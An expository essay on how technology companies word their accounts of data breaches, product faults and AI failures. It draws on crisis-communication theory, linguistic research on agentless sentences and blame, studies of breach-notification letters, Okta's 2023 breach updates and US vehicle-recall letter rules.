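# How technology companies explain the harm their systems cause

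## What a company's account of an incident is and what it does

When a technology company loses its customers' data, sells a product that injures someone or runs an AI system that does damage, it usually publishes an account of what happened. The account may be a letter, a filing with a regulator or a post on the company's website. It typically describes the event, gives a cause and lists what the company is doing in response. A fuller written account, which engineers call a postmortem, covers the incident, its causes and the planned repairs, and may be internal or public.

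People outside the company depend on its account of an incident because the company holds the logs and emails and employs the people who were there. The company also has a lot to lose from what it writes. What it tells a customer about why a server was open to the internet can later appear in a lawsuit, and the cause it names in the first week may determine whom the public blames before anyone else has investigated.

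### Writers and readers

Engineers write a company's internal account of an incident for other engineers, not for customers, investors or judges. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter on how the company keeps its large computer systems running, describes a postmortem as a record of the incident, its impact, the steps staff took to fix it, its root causes and the follow-up work. A root cause is the cause that an account presents as explaining the incident. Google's teams write a postmortem after any loss of data, for example, or when monitoring fails and a person has to discover the problem manually. Senior engineers review the draft and ask, among other things, whether the root cause is "sufficiently deep", before it goes to a wider group of engineers. Google also wants postmortems to be blameless, which means that staff examine the conditions behind an error instead of punishing the person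 who made it.

When the account is for readers outside the company, other staff help write it. In *Crisis Management and Communications*, Timothy Coombs lists the usual members of a crisis team as public relations, legal, security, operations, finance and human resources, and now the social media manager. Before any incident, public relations staff draft templates with blanks for the facts, and lawyers approve them. The team fills in the blanks when an incident happens, so some of the wording in a company's statement may have been written before the event.

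A breach notice goes to the people whose data leaked, and its layout may come from a statute. The California Legislature (2015) introduced a model form with a fixed title and headings. The statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires a company to write in plain language, title the document "Notice of Data Breach" and use headings such as "What Happened" and "What Information Was Involved". The form has no heading for who should have prevented the breach. *California Data Breach Notification Requirements*, a summary by the law firm Pillsbury, reports that a later law, SB 446, added deadlines and kept the model form.

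A recall notice is more urgent than an explanation of the incident. Coombs classes recall information as "instructing information", meaning what people need to know to protect themselves. The notice has served its purpose once an owner has read it, checked the serial number and unplugged the device, even if nobody ever explains who approved the battery.

Investors get a different account. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, set the rule for it in the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance, and Incident Disclosure* (2023). A listed company must report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, which means roughly that a reasonable investor would care about it. The SEC first proposed requiring more detail, including the progress of repairs and whether intruders had compromised any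 data, but it dropped those items after critics warned that the detail could help attackers. The filing now mainly covers the effect on the company, including its finances, reputation, customer relations and risk of being sued. The company may leave out technical detail that would hinder its response. If the filing reflects harm to other people, such as patients whose medical records leaked, it does so only as a risk that they will sue.

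Of these documents, the public blog post gives the company the most freedom. The company generally decides what headings to use, how much to tell and often whether to post anything. Coombs advises companies to respond within the first hour, partly to get their side of the story out before other people give their own accounts. A post can look like an internal postmortem, with a timeline and a root cause, even after lawyers and communications staff have reviewed every line.

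A single event can produce several documents. In *Image repair discourse and crisis communication* (1997), the communication scholar William Benoit advises companies to rank their audiences and, where it helps, to send different messages to different groups, though he warns that contradictory messages are risky. An outsider can look for contradictions by comparing a company's letter to customers with its filing for investors.

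### Cause, responsibility and repair

Accounts of incidents often don't distinguish between what caused the event, who was responsible for preventing it, and who must repair the harm. An invented case shows how these questions differ.

Suppose a company called Larkfield stores patient records for dental clinics. On a Friday, an engineer turns off the password check on a backup server to run a test and forgets to turn it back on. Over the weekend, a thief finds the server and copies 40,000 records. A year earlier, Larkfield's managers had turned down a request for a tool that would have spotted the open server within minutes, saying it cost too much.

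The thief's decision, the engineer's lapse and the missing tool all caused the theft, in the sense that the records would have been safe if any one of them had been different. A company writing about the incident usually calls one of these the root cause. It describes the others as contributing factors, meaning conditions that made the incident possible or worse, or leaves them out.

Responsibility for prevention depends on who had which duties, which a server log cannot show. Larkfield had promised the clinics that it would keep the records safe. Its managers decided how much to spend on keeping that promise, and the engineer had a duty to restore the password check. The thief caused the theft most directly and is to blame for it, but had no duty to guard the server.

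The duty to repair the harm may not fall on whoever was at fault. Larkfield probably owes the clinics something under its contracts. The clinics may owe their patients a warning even though they did nothing wrong, while the engineer who made the mistake may have no legal duty to the patients.

Larkfield might publish this sentence: "A criminal exploited a server misconfiguration, and we are offering patients a year of free credit monitoring." The sentence is true, and it includes both a cause and an offer of repair. A hurried reader could easily conclude that Larkfield has also dealt with its responsibility, but it has not, because the sentence leaves out the managers' decision about the tool.

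A company that offers to fix a problem while denying responsibility for it is not necessarily being evasive. After someone poisoned Tylenol capsules, the painkiller's maker denied responsibility for the deaths, successfully in Benoit's view, but still introduced tamper-resistant packaging.

### Two theories of what companies say

Benoit's theory of image repair starts from the accusation. A company's image is in danger when an audience believes that the company is responsible for an act and that the act was offensive. The audience's beliefs matter more here than what happened. Benoit sorts the possible replies into five strategies, which Larkfield could use as follows.

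| Strategy | Forms it can take | What Larkfield might write |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Deny the act or the harm; shift the blame to someone else | "Our hosting supplier left the server open." |
| Evading responsibility | Claim provocation, a lack of information or control, an accident, or good intentions | "The setting changed inadvertently during routine testing." |
| Reducing offensiveness | Praise the company's record, minimise the harm, contrast the act with something worse, place it in a kinder context, attack the accuser, or compensate victims | "The thief took no payment details." |
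| Corrective action | Restore what was there before; prevent a repetition | "We have installed a tool that detects open servers." |
| Mortification | Admit fault and ask for forgiveness | "We should have bought that tool last year, and we are sorry." |

Benoit draws his examples from older industries, but the strategies are familiar. When customers accused the retailer Sears of fraud in its car repairs, its chairman called the mistakes "inadvertent". After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska, Exxon's chairman blamed state officials and the Coast Guard for delays in the clean-up, and the company tried to blame the ship's captain for the spill itself. Benoit argues that even if the captain was to blame, Exxon should share the responsibility because it had hired him and given him command. When AT&T's long-distance service failed in New York, the company also blamed others at first,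 but its chairman later apologised and promised to spend billions on reliability.

Benoit's theory predicts little beyond that a company will use something from the table, probably several things at once, and that its lawyers may discourage it from using the bottom row, because an apology can invite lawsuits. The categories are so wide that it is hard to imagine a statement that would count against the theory, so it is more useful as a vocabulary. Benoit's advice is more definite. He says a company that is at fault should probably admit it immediately, because a false denial will badly damage its credibility if the truth comes out.

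Coombs agrees that a list of strategies has little use by itself. His situational crisis communication theory tries to match the strategy to the situation. It rests on attribution theory, the psychological idea that people look for the causes of sudden, bad events and grow angry with whomever they hold responsible. Crises then fall into classes according to how much responsibility the public is likely to assign:

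- In a victim crisis the organisation bears minimal responsibility. Examples are natural disasters, false rumours, workplace violence and tampering by an outsider.
- In an accidental crisis it bears a little. The main examples are accidents and harmful products that result from a technical error.
- In a preventable crisis it bears a lot. Here Coombs puts accidents and harmful products that result from human error, along with misdeeds by management that put people at risk or break the law.

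A history of similar crises or a bad reputation makes the threat worse in every class. Coombs recommends that any response begin with safety instructions and sympathy for victims. That may be enough for a victim crisis. An accidental crisis also requires an excuse or a justification, and a preventable one requires compensation or an apology. Denial is suitable only for rumours and challenges to the organisation's conduct.

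This is advice about what companies should say to protect their reputations, and Coombs and others have tested it in experiments on readers. We can use it to predict what companies will say only if managers follow it, or respond to the same pressures without having read it. If they do, we should expect excuses after technical failures and apologies after human errors.

The theft at Larkfield fits several of the theory's classes of crisis. It can be called a victim crisis because an outsider broke in, a technical error because no alarm went off, a human error by the engineer, and arguably a misdeed by the managers who refused to pay for the tool. Larkfield writes the first description that most people will read, and because an excuse costs less than compensation, it has a reason to call the event a break-in or a technical fault. In practice, the company's wording therefore helps to decide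 the class of crisis, although in the theory a manager looks up the class before choosing the words.

Incidents involving AI are even harder to classify. Choi (2024), in *The Role of Ethics of Care Messaging in AI Crisis Communication*, argues that AI failures do not fit well in the category of technical errors, because biased training data can lead a system that appears technically sound to make discriminatory decisions. One of Choi's examples is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Within 24 hours it was posting offensive material that it had learned from users. One could call this a software fault, sabotage by outsiders or a foreseeable result of Microsoft's decision to let Tay learn from strangers, and each description would put the incident in a different class. Companies also differ in how they present their role. Myroniuk (2026), in *Crisis communication of Big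 Tech firms during AI-related ethical scandals*, found that Google, OpenAI and Amazon framed their responsibility differently.

### Accountability

Benoit and Coombs are mainly interested in what an account does for the company's reputation. The most useful definition for judging whether the company has answered for its conduct comes from the study of government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum need not punish anyone, but Bovens argues that without the possibility of consequences, the actor is only providing information.

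Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* separates accountability as a virtue, a quality that people praise in an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism through which someone can hold the organisation to account. The second sense is the one that matters for judging a company's account of an incident, and it is narrower than the everyday sense in which an executive "takes accountability" by sounding sorry. Bovens had European public bodies in mind, but his definition can also apply to a company.

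By this standard, publishing an account is not enough. A securities filing comes fairly close, since the company has to file it and the SEC can ask questions and bring a case. A breach notice is also compulsory, but a patient who wants to question Larkfield about it will need a regulator or a lawyer. Bovens would call a voluntary blog post on its own a monologue. But he accepts informal obligations, such as the pressure to hold a press conference, and informal consequences, such as bad publicity, so a post may meet the standard if reporters then criticize it in detail with the company present.

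Accountability also does not require the company to name the engineer. Outsiders often cannot tell what each of the many people involved contributed to an organisation's conduct, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. One solution is to hold the organisation itself to account for the outcome. A regulator could fine Larkfield without learning who turned off the password check, but would find it much harder to judge the company's conduct without knowing about the tool that the managers refused to buy.

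### Judging the wording

A vague account is not necessarily dishonest. Engineers may leave out a colleague's name because they follow blameless practice. Lawyers may keep technical detail out of a filing because the SEC allows it, and a first notice may lack detail because the investigation has barely begun. To show that an account is evasive, one has to compare it with what its author knew at the time and what other people found later, because wording alone is not proof.

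The Exxon case shows why both comparisons are needed. An Exxon official told National Public Radio that the company had counted just 300 birds and 70 otters. Benoit quotes a newspaper report that Alaska had by then retrieved the corpses of tens of thousands of seabirds and hundreds of otters. The state's figures show that Exxon's count greatly understated the damage, but not that the official lied, because Exxon may really have counted 300 birds. To determine whether the official lied, we would need to know what the official had seen before the interview.

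Larkfield's explanation, "misconfiguration", is a fair description on Monday morning, when the staff know only that the server was open. Suppose that a month later someone finds the managers' refusal in an old email. If Larkfield still offers "misconfiguration" as the whole explanation, it is leaving out something it knows.

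## How a sentence can leave out who acted

Someone at Larkfield misconfigured a server. Replacing the verb with the noun "misconfiguration" lets the company report the result without mentioning that person. Other English constructions do the same, but they differ in how much they leave out and how easily a reader can notice the omission.

### One fact in six forms

Suppose Larkfield has to report that its engineer exposed 40,000 records. The engineer is the agent, the grammatical term for whoever performs an action.

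| Form | Larkfield's sentence | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Active | "Our engineer exposed 40,000 records." | Nothing |
| Passive with an agent | "40,000 records were exposed by our engineer." | Nothing, though the records now come first |
| Agentless passive | "40,000 records were exposed." | The engineer |
| Nominalisation | "The exposure of 40,000 records lasted a weekend." | The engineer, and the verb that invites the question "by whom?" |
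| Inanimate subject | "A server setting exposed 40,000 records." | The engineer, whose place a thing now takes |
| Event without a cause | "An exposure of 40,000 records occurred." | The engineer and any hint of a cause |

The linguist Geoffrey Pullum calls a passive with a "by" phrase long and one without it short. *Fear and Loathing of the English Passive* (Pullum, 2010) explains that a long passive can put special emphasis on the agent, because the "by" phrase comes at the end. A short passive still implies that some person or circumstance was responsible, so an attentive reader of "the records were exposed" can ask who exposed them.

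It is harder to ask who acted when a sentence uses a nominalisation, which turns a verb into a noun. A sentence about how long "the exposure" lasted treats the exposure as something that already exists and describes its duration. A nominalisation can still identify the company, as "our" does in "our exposure of 40,000 records".

A sentence with an inanimate subject can leave out who acted without a visible gap. "A server setting exposed 40,000 records" looks like a complete explanation because it has a subject, a verb and an object, but it doesn't identify who changed the setting. If the fault had been in the software, Larkfield could have written "a bug exposed 40,000 records", which leaves out who wrote the code and who released it without testing it. An AI system can also be the subject of such a sentence.

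The sentence with "occurred" leaves out the most, and it is in the active voice. "The records leaked" is also active, and its verb is intransitive, meaning it takes no object. The same verb can be transitive, as in "an employee leaked the records", and then it needs someone to do the leaking.

Even the most complete of the six versions leaves out the managers' refusal to buy the monitoring tool. That refusal was a separate action, so rewording a sentence about the engineer can't add it.

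### Finding and counting missing agents

The practice of checking whether a text leaves out who acted comes from critical linguistics, which studies how wording serves powerful groups. In a classic analysis, Tony Trew examined how *The Times* and the *Rhodesian Herald* reported unrest in 1975. Police had opened fire and killed demonstrators, but the papers' accounts of the "riots" left the police out. Trew argued that the papers had to suppress white regimes' use of violence in order to justify white rule in Africa.

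In *The representation of social actors*, Van Leeuwen retells Trew's case and builds a more general method. He starts from the people involved in an event instead of from the grammar, because grammatical roles often don't match who did what. In a sentence about people who "received a sudden cold-shoulder from neighbours", the grammatical agents are the people whom the neighbours snubbed. A search for passives would miss this mismatch.

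Van Leeuwen distinguishes three ways of leaving people out. A text suppresses an actor if it mentions the action but never identifies who did it. It backgrounds an actor if it does not name them with the action but mentions them elsewhere, so a reader can work out who acted. A text may also omit both the actor and the action. An analyst can discover this omission only by comparing the text with another account of the same events.

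Van Leeuwen's main example is a 1990 newspaper article about immigration to Australia. It cites surveys of public opinion without identifying who ran them, which makes their results harder to contest. He also counted how often the article pushed migrants into the background, and found that it did so in 17% of cases when discussing racism abroad and 36% when discussing Australian policy. He does not claim much for such statistics, but the comparison is informative because both figures come from the same article, with the same writer and readers.

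A coder applying the method to Larkfield's notice would first list the actions: turning off the password check, failing to restore it and copying the records. For each one, the coder would note who did it and whether the notice names that actor beside the action, elsewhere or not at all. This takes judgement because, as Van Leeuwen admits, it is often hard to know whether a writer expects readers to fill in a missing actor.

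Software can check sentences for passives faster than a person can, but more crudely. *Linguistic Passiveness in Earnings Calls and Stock Returns* (2026) studies the calls in which executives discuss results with investors. It uses PassivePy, a program that analyses the grammar of each sentence and applies five rules to detect passives. The score is the share of sentences that are passive. "40,000 records were exposed by our engineer" counts as passive and "an exposure occurred" does not, so a company could lower its score by leaving out more of what happened.

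*Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (2026) covers a wider range of research on generative AI in universities. Its rules picked out 800 passives, 780 of them without an agent, and 1,152 nominalisations about responsibility. The study cautions that these figures are not a precise measure of grammar. It finds the nominalisations more significant than the deleted agents, since a phrase such as "governance is needed" can suggest that somebody is in charge without identifying who would pay for the governance or enforce it.

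A count of missing agents means little without a comparison. *Officer-Involved* (Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues, 2025) compares how American television news covered killings by police and killings by civilians, using about 200,000 stories from 2013 to 2019. The software linked different expressions for the same person, such as "the officer" and "he", and labelled who did what to whom. It then looked for passives, missing agents, nominalisations ("deadly officer-involved shooting") and intransitive verbs ("a man dies").

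At least one of these constructions appeared in 35.6% of stories about killings by police and 28.8% of stories about killings by civilians. The gap was wider in the first sentence of a story, where the wording matters most. The researchers included killings by civilians only if the story identified a suspect, because a reporter who doesn't know who the killer is has a good reason to write "a man was killed". On the first day of an investigation, a company may not know who acted either.

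Moreno-Medina and colleagues also collected the statements six police departments issued after shootings. When a department's statement obscured who had acted, news coverage of the same shooting tended to obscure it too. This is only a correlation, but it held within departments, and the researchers think the wording probably starts with the police. If reporters treat corporate statements the same way, a company's wording could reach many people who never read the statement itself.

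### Does the wording change whom readers blame?

The best-known evidence comes from three experiments in *How much for a transitive?* (Fausey and Boroditsky, 2010). In the first, 236 Stanford students read about Mrs Smith, who accidentally starts a fire as she gets up from a restaurant table. One group read that she "toppled the candle" and "ignited the whole tablecloth", and the other that "the candle toppled" and the tablecloth "ignited". Both versions described the same events with the same nouns, verbs and adjectives.

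The students rated how much Mrs Smith was to blame on a scale from 1 to 7. Their average rating was 4.83 after the first version and 4.01 after the second. When asked how much of the $1,500 damage she should pay, they said $935 on average after the first version and $689 after the second. Both gaps are about half a standard deviation (d = 0.53 for blame and 0.52 for money), which psychologists usually call a medium effect.

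The second experiment tested whether wording still matters when someone else has already judged the blame. It told 179 students that an independent panel had rated Mrs Smith's blame at 1, 4 or 7 on a scale from 0 to 8. Those who read that she had toppled the candle still charged her more than the other students did, $731 compared with $578. But the panel's rating had a much larger effect than the wording. Students charged her an average of $426 when the rating was 1 and $974 when it was 7.

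For the third experiment, Fausey and Boroditsky chose an event that most people already knew. At the 2004 Super Bowl, Justin Timberlake pulled off part of Janet Jackson's costume and exposed her breast on national television. The 589 online participants read either that he "tore part of the bodice" or that "part of the bodice tore". They assigned him 39% of the blame after the first wording and 30% after the second. The average fine they proposed was about $89,000 after the first wording and $58,000 after the second, although the most common answer was zero. Some participants also watched the video, and the wording still affected their answers.

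Later researchers have repeated parts of this work with mixed results. Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić repeated the two restaurant experiments in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame* (2022). With American adults, they found effects of about the original size. With Croatian students, the first experiment produced a smaller effect on blame and no effect on the money, and the second produced no effect. A conference poster, *'he Ignited the Napkin' Versus 'the Napkin Ignited'* (Sudo, Durant and colleagues, 2019), also reports the effect among American undergraduates.

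These studies all rely on the same accident with a napkin. Posavec (2023), in *Uloga lingvističke agentivnosti u pripisivanju krivnje nakon slučajnih događaja*, a master's thesis from Zagreb, tried 13 new stories on 462 Croatian speakers. The verbs affected blame in four stories and punishment in none. Since Posavec ran the stories only in Croatian, we can't tell whether the language or the choice of story explains the weaker results. The effect seems solid for one story in English, but I would not assume it carries over to a story about a server in a data centre.

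Fausey and Boroditsky compared two active versions and say explicitly that this is not the contrast between active and passive, though people often cite them against the passive voice. Moreno-Medina and colleagues did test passives. They gave 2,402 people a news story about a police killing in one of four forms: active, passive with the officer named as agent, agentless passive, or intransitive. Readers held the officer less responsible and wanted lighter penalties when the wording obscured the officer's role, and the effects tended to grow the more the wording obscured it. The effects were smaller when the story mentioned that the victim had a weapon, but the two forms without an agent still made a difference.

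Older experiments on reports of rape had less consistent results. *The Impact of the #MeToo Movement on Language at Court* (2022) describes one in which men, but not women, held the perpetrator more responsible after reading a report in the active voice.

The main experiment on traffic crashes, *Does news coverage of traffic crashes affect perceived blame and preferred solutions?* (Goddard, Ralph and colleagues, 2019), varied the wording of a crash report and asked readers whom they blamed. In one change, described in the Bloustein School's *Does news coverage of crashes affect perceived blame?* (2020), "A pedestrian was hit and killed" became "A pedestrian was hit and killed by a car." Text that focused on the driver reduced blame for the victim by 30%, according to *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2020), a summary by the campaign group PedalLove.

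It is unclear how much of that reduction was due to grammar. Posavec objects that Goddard and colleagues only described their results, and that their versions differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of agentive wording. The revised sentence about the pedestrian is still passive, and its agent is a car. Hannigan (2021), in *News coverage affects perceived blame in traffic crashes*, asks why we say that a car hit a person when we would never say that a hammer did.

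Details can also shift blame. In *Hey Reporters, Stop Blaming Crashes on the Victims* (2019), Goddard and colleagues advise journalists who mention that a pedestrian was outside a crosswalk to check whether there was a crosswalk to use. Larkfield could similarly shift blame to patients by mentioning, in an active sentence, that many of them had reused old passwords.

One possible reason readers respond to the verb, even when the facts are the same, is that it changes how they picture the event. Fausey and Boroditsky mention another, that readers take the choice of words as a clue to what the writer thinks. That would be reasonable if writers choose verbs that fit their beliefs, and there is some evidence that they do. In *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, people watched someone cause damage and then described it. Those who thought the damage was intentional were more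 likely to use transitive verbs. Readers have more reason to be careful with such clues from a company than from a bystander, because the company has an interest in what they conclude.

### In defence of the passive

Pullum thinks the usual complaints about the passive are nonsense, and much of his case is convincing. Many critics cannot identify a passive. A BBC blog post offered "Five girls have died" as an example, and a business magazine described software that would flag "bombs land" as passive. Both are active. So are "mistakes happened" and "a struggle ensued", which other critics have called passive because nobody in them seems to be responsible.

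Passives are also common. Pullum cites a count in which about 13% of the transitive verbs in typical prose are passive. The figure is 20% in George Orwell's essay "Politics and the English Language", which tells writers never to use the passive where they can use the active. A count of passives alone is therefore no evidence of evasion in a breach notice.

Writers often leave out the agent because it is irrelevant or unknown. Pullum gives an example from chemistry, that metallic sodium "is usually shipped in oil-filled canisters", where naming the shippers would be silly. An engineer who writes that "backups are encrypted nightly" omits the agent for the same reason. A long passive, which names the agent after "by", can also help a reader follow the text. Pullum points out that the agent in such a sentence must be at least as new to the reader as the subject. A patient who opens a letter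 about her dental records already has the records in mind, so "your records were copied by a thief" is a natural way to introduce the thief.

Insisting on the active voice can also do harm. *Language Bias in Accident Investigation* (Vesel, 2012) examined the US Forest Service's guide for investigating serious accidents and concluded that its language and report structure made objective analysis impossible. In Posavec's account of Vesel's later work, investigators who follow instructions to always use active verbs and be brief are more likely to settle on a human cause and blame the people involved without considering the wider circumstances. According to NASA slides on accident reports, English speakers also tend to presume that whoever was closest to an event caused it.

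At Larkfield, that person is the engineer. "Our engineer exposed 40,000 records" is the clearest of the six sentences and possibly the most unfair, because it directs readers' attention to the person with the least power over the budget. For a related reason, Google writes blameless postmortems, which do not fault individuals.

### The recoverability test

Pullum's objections rule out any test based on counting passives, but they do not apply to van Leeuwen's distinction between actors the reader can identify from elsewhere in the text and actors the reader cannot. A better test of a company's account may therefore be whether the reader can tell from the rest of the document who made the decision.

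To apply the test, take each action that contributed to the harm and look through the whole document for whoever decided on it. A role or a department is enough, so a company can pass without naming an employee. Here are two notices that Larkfield might send:

- "The password check on a backup server was turned off on Friday for a test and was not restored. Our infrastructure team runs these tests, and its manager had approved this one without a plan for restoring the check."
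- "We discovered a misconfiguration on Monday. We closed the server within an hour, and we have hired outside experts to help us protect your data."

The first notice passes the test because its second sentence identifies the team and the manager that its first sentence leaves out. The second notice fails, although it has no passives and a program that counts them would rate it higher. In it, "we" discovered, closed and hired, but the one thing that went wrong appears only as a noun, with no mention of who did it. A reader may guess that Larkfield misconfigured its own server, but based on the notice, it could equally have been a hosting supplier.

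A company may also leave out who acted because it doesn't know yet. Larkfield can't be expected to name a thief whom nobody has caught, but it should know who approved its own test.

The test also can't detect an omission that leaves no trace in the wording. Neither notice mentions that managers turned down the monitoring tool a year earlier. Readers won't find a passive verb or abstract noun that makes them wonder who refused the tool, because they don't know anyone asked for it. To learn of that decision, they would need the old email or an account from someone who had read it.

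## Notices to the people affected: data breaches and product recalls

A breach letter may be the only account of the theft that Larkfield's patients ever see. The law requires companies to send these letters, just as it requires carmakers to write to owners whose cars have a dangerous fault. In the United States, the company chooses most of the words in a breach letter, but a federal regulation dictates the most important sentences in a recall letter. Comparing the two shows how companies use their freedom to choose the wording and, less clearly, what changes when regulation limits it.

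### What companies put in breach letters

State laws govern most American breach letters. *Proving Limits of State Data Breach Notification Laws* (Bisogni, 2016) found that 47 states had such a law but only 15 specified anything about the letter's contents. Nine of those required a general description of what had happened, and four required the date of the breach.

Bisogni collected 445 letters from 2014 that the attorneys general of California, Maryland, New Hampshire and Vermont had put online, and coded them sentence by sentence. For *You 'Might' Be Affected*, Zou, Danino and colleagues (2019) used Maryland's records for the first half of 2018. They removed duplicates and files without a letter to consumers, then randomly selected half of the rest, leaving 161 notices from 159 companies. Three researchers first coded the same 20 notices to check their agreement (Fleiss' kappa was 0.75,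 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), then divided up the whole sample.

Most companies give a cause for the breach. Zou and colleagues found one in 93% of notices, most often unauthorised access, phishing or malware. Sixteen companies blamed an inadvertent human error. But even vague explanations counted as causes. Eleven notices cited "unauthorized access" without indicating who had got into what. Bisogni rated 92% of letters as transparent about the event, but a company needed to meet only two of three conditions: specifying the type of event, describing its cause and indicating how the organisation had reacted. Larkfield could earn that rating by writing "a criminal got in through a misconfiguration, and we have hired experts".

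None of the 445 letters Bisogni studied gave the number of records involved. The companies had often chosen to leave it out, since they gave the number to the attorney general in letters sent at about the same time. Recipients don't need the total to protect themselves, but it is the simplest measure of how badly the company failed.

Bisogni also recorded whether companies apologised and whether they played down the consequences, with phrases such as "we have no reason to believe".

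| Cause of the breach | Letters | Apologised | Reassuring tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended disclosure, such as a misdirected email | 101 | 52% | 45% |
| Insider | 46 | 52% | 22% |
| Lost or stolen papers and devices | 74 | 46% | 41% |
| Hacking or malware | 210 | 30% | 18% |

Companies apologised more often when their own staff were at fault than when an outsider broke in, which fits Coombs's theory fairly well. Bisogni thinks companies used a reassuring tone to minimise the problem where readers could most easily hold them responsible. That may be right, but an email sent to the wrong customer is also usually less dangerous than a theft by criminals, so some of the reassurance was probably justified. The table doesn't show how much of the reassurance each explanation accounts for.

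Bisogni classed 103 of the letters, or 23%, as belittling the event. Some were so bland that a recipient could mistake them for junk mail.

### "May have been" and "no evidence"

Zou and colleagues found hedges such as "may" and "likely" in 70% of notices. One company wrote of an incident "that may have affected your payment card information". Only 14% stated clearly that the incident had exposed the reader's data. One of these told employees that a file with their tax information "was sent in response to the fraudulent email". The passive leaves out who fell for the email, but the sentence is still much more useful to employees than an active one with "may" in it, because they now know that a criminal has their tax details.

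"May" in a breach notice can mean that the company doesn't know whether the thief took anything, or that it doesn't know whether the stolen files included the reader's data. The company can often answer the second question by searching those files for the reader's name. Whether it can answer the first depends on what its systems recorded.

The same is true of "we have no evidence". Suppose Larkfield thinks there is a 50% chance that the thief opened a folder of X-rays. If its logs would catch this nine times out of ten and they show nothing, the chance falls to about 9%. If logging was off, the chance stays at 50%. Larkfield could truthfully write "we have no evidence that anyone opened your X-rays" in either case, and the patient couldn't tell whether the logs had been on.

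Claims about misuse are weaker still. Zou and colleagues found some version of "no evidence of misuse" in 40% of notices. But a company may have no evidence because reports of misuse don't reach it. If someone uses a stolen identity number to take out a loan eight months after a breach, the victim will complain to the lender, which has no reason to contact the breached company. Zou and colleagues accept that these statements may be accurate but point out that they don't rule out future misuse. Only nine notices explained how a criminal could use the stolen data, for example to make purchases with a card number and billing address.

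Some government templates for breach letters also soften the news in this way. Veltsos (2012) analysed 13 templates from state and federal agencies, and two of them suggested that the lost data might never be used.

The advice in breach letters is also hard to find and read. The median notice in Zou and colleagues' sample had 1,575 words and recommended eight actions. By a standard formula based on word and sentence length, 97% were at least fairly difficult to read. One of the most effective measures is a credit freeze, which stops lenders from opening new accounts in a person's name, but 73% of notices listed it only in an appendix. Few explained that a freeze protects people better than a fraud alert, which often appeared alongside it. Of the 124 companies that offered a free protection service, only 46 used formatting to highlight the sign-up deadline.

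The advice in a breach letter may come too late. In the letters that gave the relevant dates, Bisogni found that companies took an average of 38 days to write to people after discovering a breach. They wrote an average of about 133 days after the breach itself, although a few very long cases raised that figure and the median was 58 days. After a hack, the average was 157 days. Much of the delay came before the company discovered the breach, and a rule requiring prompt letters cannot remove that part.

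### Okta's changing number

Okta, whose software manages logins for other companies' employees, had to expand its account of a 2023 breach. On 20 October it disclosed that an intruder had used a stolen credential to view files in its customer support system. On 3 November it said the intruder had reached files belonging to 134 customers, less than 1% of the total. At the end of November it announced that the intruder had also downloaded a report with the names and email addresses of all users of that support system. This affected nearly all of Okta's customers, apart from some government clients on a separate system.

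The two statements are counts of different things. As far as is known, 134 was the correct number of customers whose files the intruder had reached. But a customer who read the early November post would reasonably have taken that number as the size of the breach and concluded that she was probably not affected.

Okta's explanation for the change shows how a company can miss evidence it already has. Its staff had recreated the report the intruder downloaded but left a filter on, so their version was much smaller. The logs had recorded the size of the real download, and when Okta compared the two sizes and removed the filter, it realised what the intruder had taken.

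This was the second time Okta had misread its logs. It also admitted that for 14 days it had failed to spot suspicious downloads, even though a customer had warned it of a possible breach. The investigators were searching for the log entry that appears when someone opens a file through a support case, but the intruder had gone directly to a list of files, which produces a different entry. During those two weeks, Okta could truthfully have written "we have found no evidence of suspicious downloads".

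The final update was better. Okta said it had no direct knowledge or evidence that anyone was exploiting the contact details, but it also warned that the intruder might use them to trick customers' staff, and told administrators how to protect their accounts. Okta wrote these posts for business customers, but statutory letters to consumers can mislead in the same way, because a number in a company's first account is often only what it has found so far. Okta could have written "at least 134" and explained which downloads it had not yet checked.

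### The sentences a carmaker has to write

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, sets out its rules for recall letters in *Defect and Noncompliance Notification* (2022). Section 577.5 requires the manufacturer to put "IMPORTANT SAFETY RECALL" at the top in capitals, followed by a statement that the notice applies to the owner's vehicle, with its identification number. After a sentence citing the law, the manufacturer must write that it "has decided that a defect which relates to motor vehicle safety exists in" the vehicles concerned. The rules provide a different sentence for vehicles that fail a federal standard.

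The manufacturer can describe the fault in its own words, but the regulation lists what the description must cover. The manufacturer has to identify the part, the malfunction, the conditions that may cause it and any precautions owners should take until the repair. If the fault could lead to a crash, the manufacturer must either state that this can happen without warning or describe the warning signs. It also has to explain how and when it will fix the fault, whether the repair is free and how to complain to NHTSA.

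Section 577.8 forbids the manufacturer to state or imply in its letter to owners that there is no defect, that the defect has nothing to do with safety, or that the owner's own vehicle doesn't have it. However, if the manufacturer determines that some of the vehicles may not have the defect, it may say so. The manufacturer must normally send its draft to NHTSA at least five working days before mailing, and a letter that breaks the rules violates federal law.

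If a similar rule applied to Larkfield, its letter might begin: "Larkfield has decided that a defect which relates to the safety of your records exists in its backup server. Thieves can copy your records without prior warning." Patients would probably, and rightly, find this more alarming than "a misconfiguration may have affected some information".

However, the prescribed sentence presents the company only as the party that decided "a defect exists", not as the one that designed or built it. The rule also doesn't require the manufacturer to state when it first learned of the problem or whether anyone has been hurt. A letter could comply fully with section 577.5 and still fail the test of whether a reader can find out who made the harmful decision. That is consistent with the regulation's stated purpose, which is to inform owners and motivate them to get their vehicles repaired.

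### How much the comparison can show

The recall rules show that a regulator can take away a company's most tempting hedges by writing the key sentence itself and banning hints that contradict it. It is harder to say whether this leaves readers better off than breach letters do, because Zou and colleagues, Bisogni and Veltsos coded only breach letters and templates. Their findings allow a comparison only between what companies wrote in breach letters and what a rule tells them to write in recall letters.

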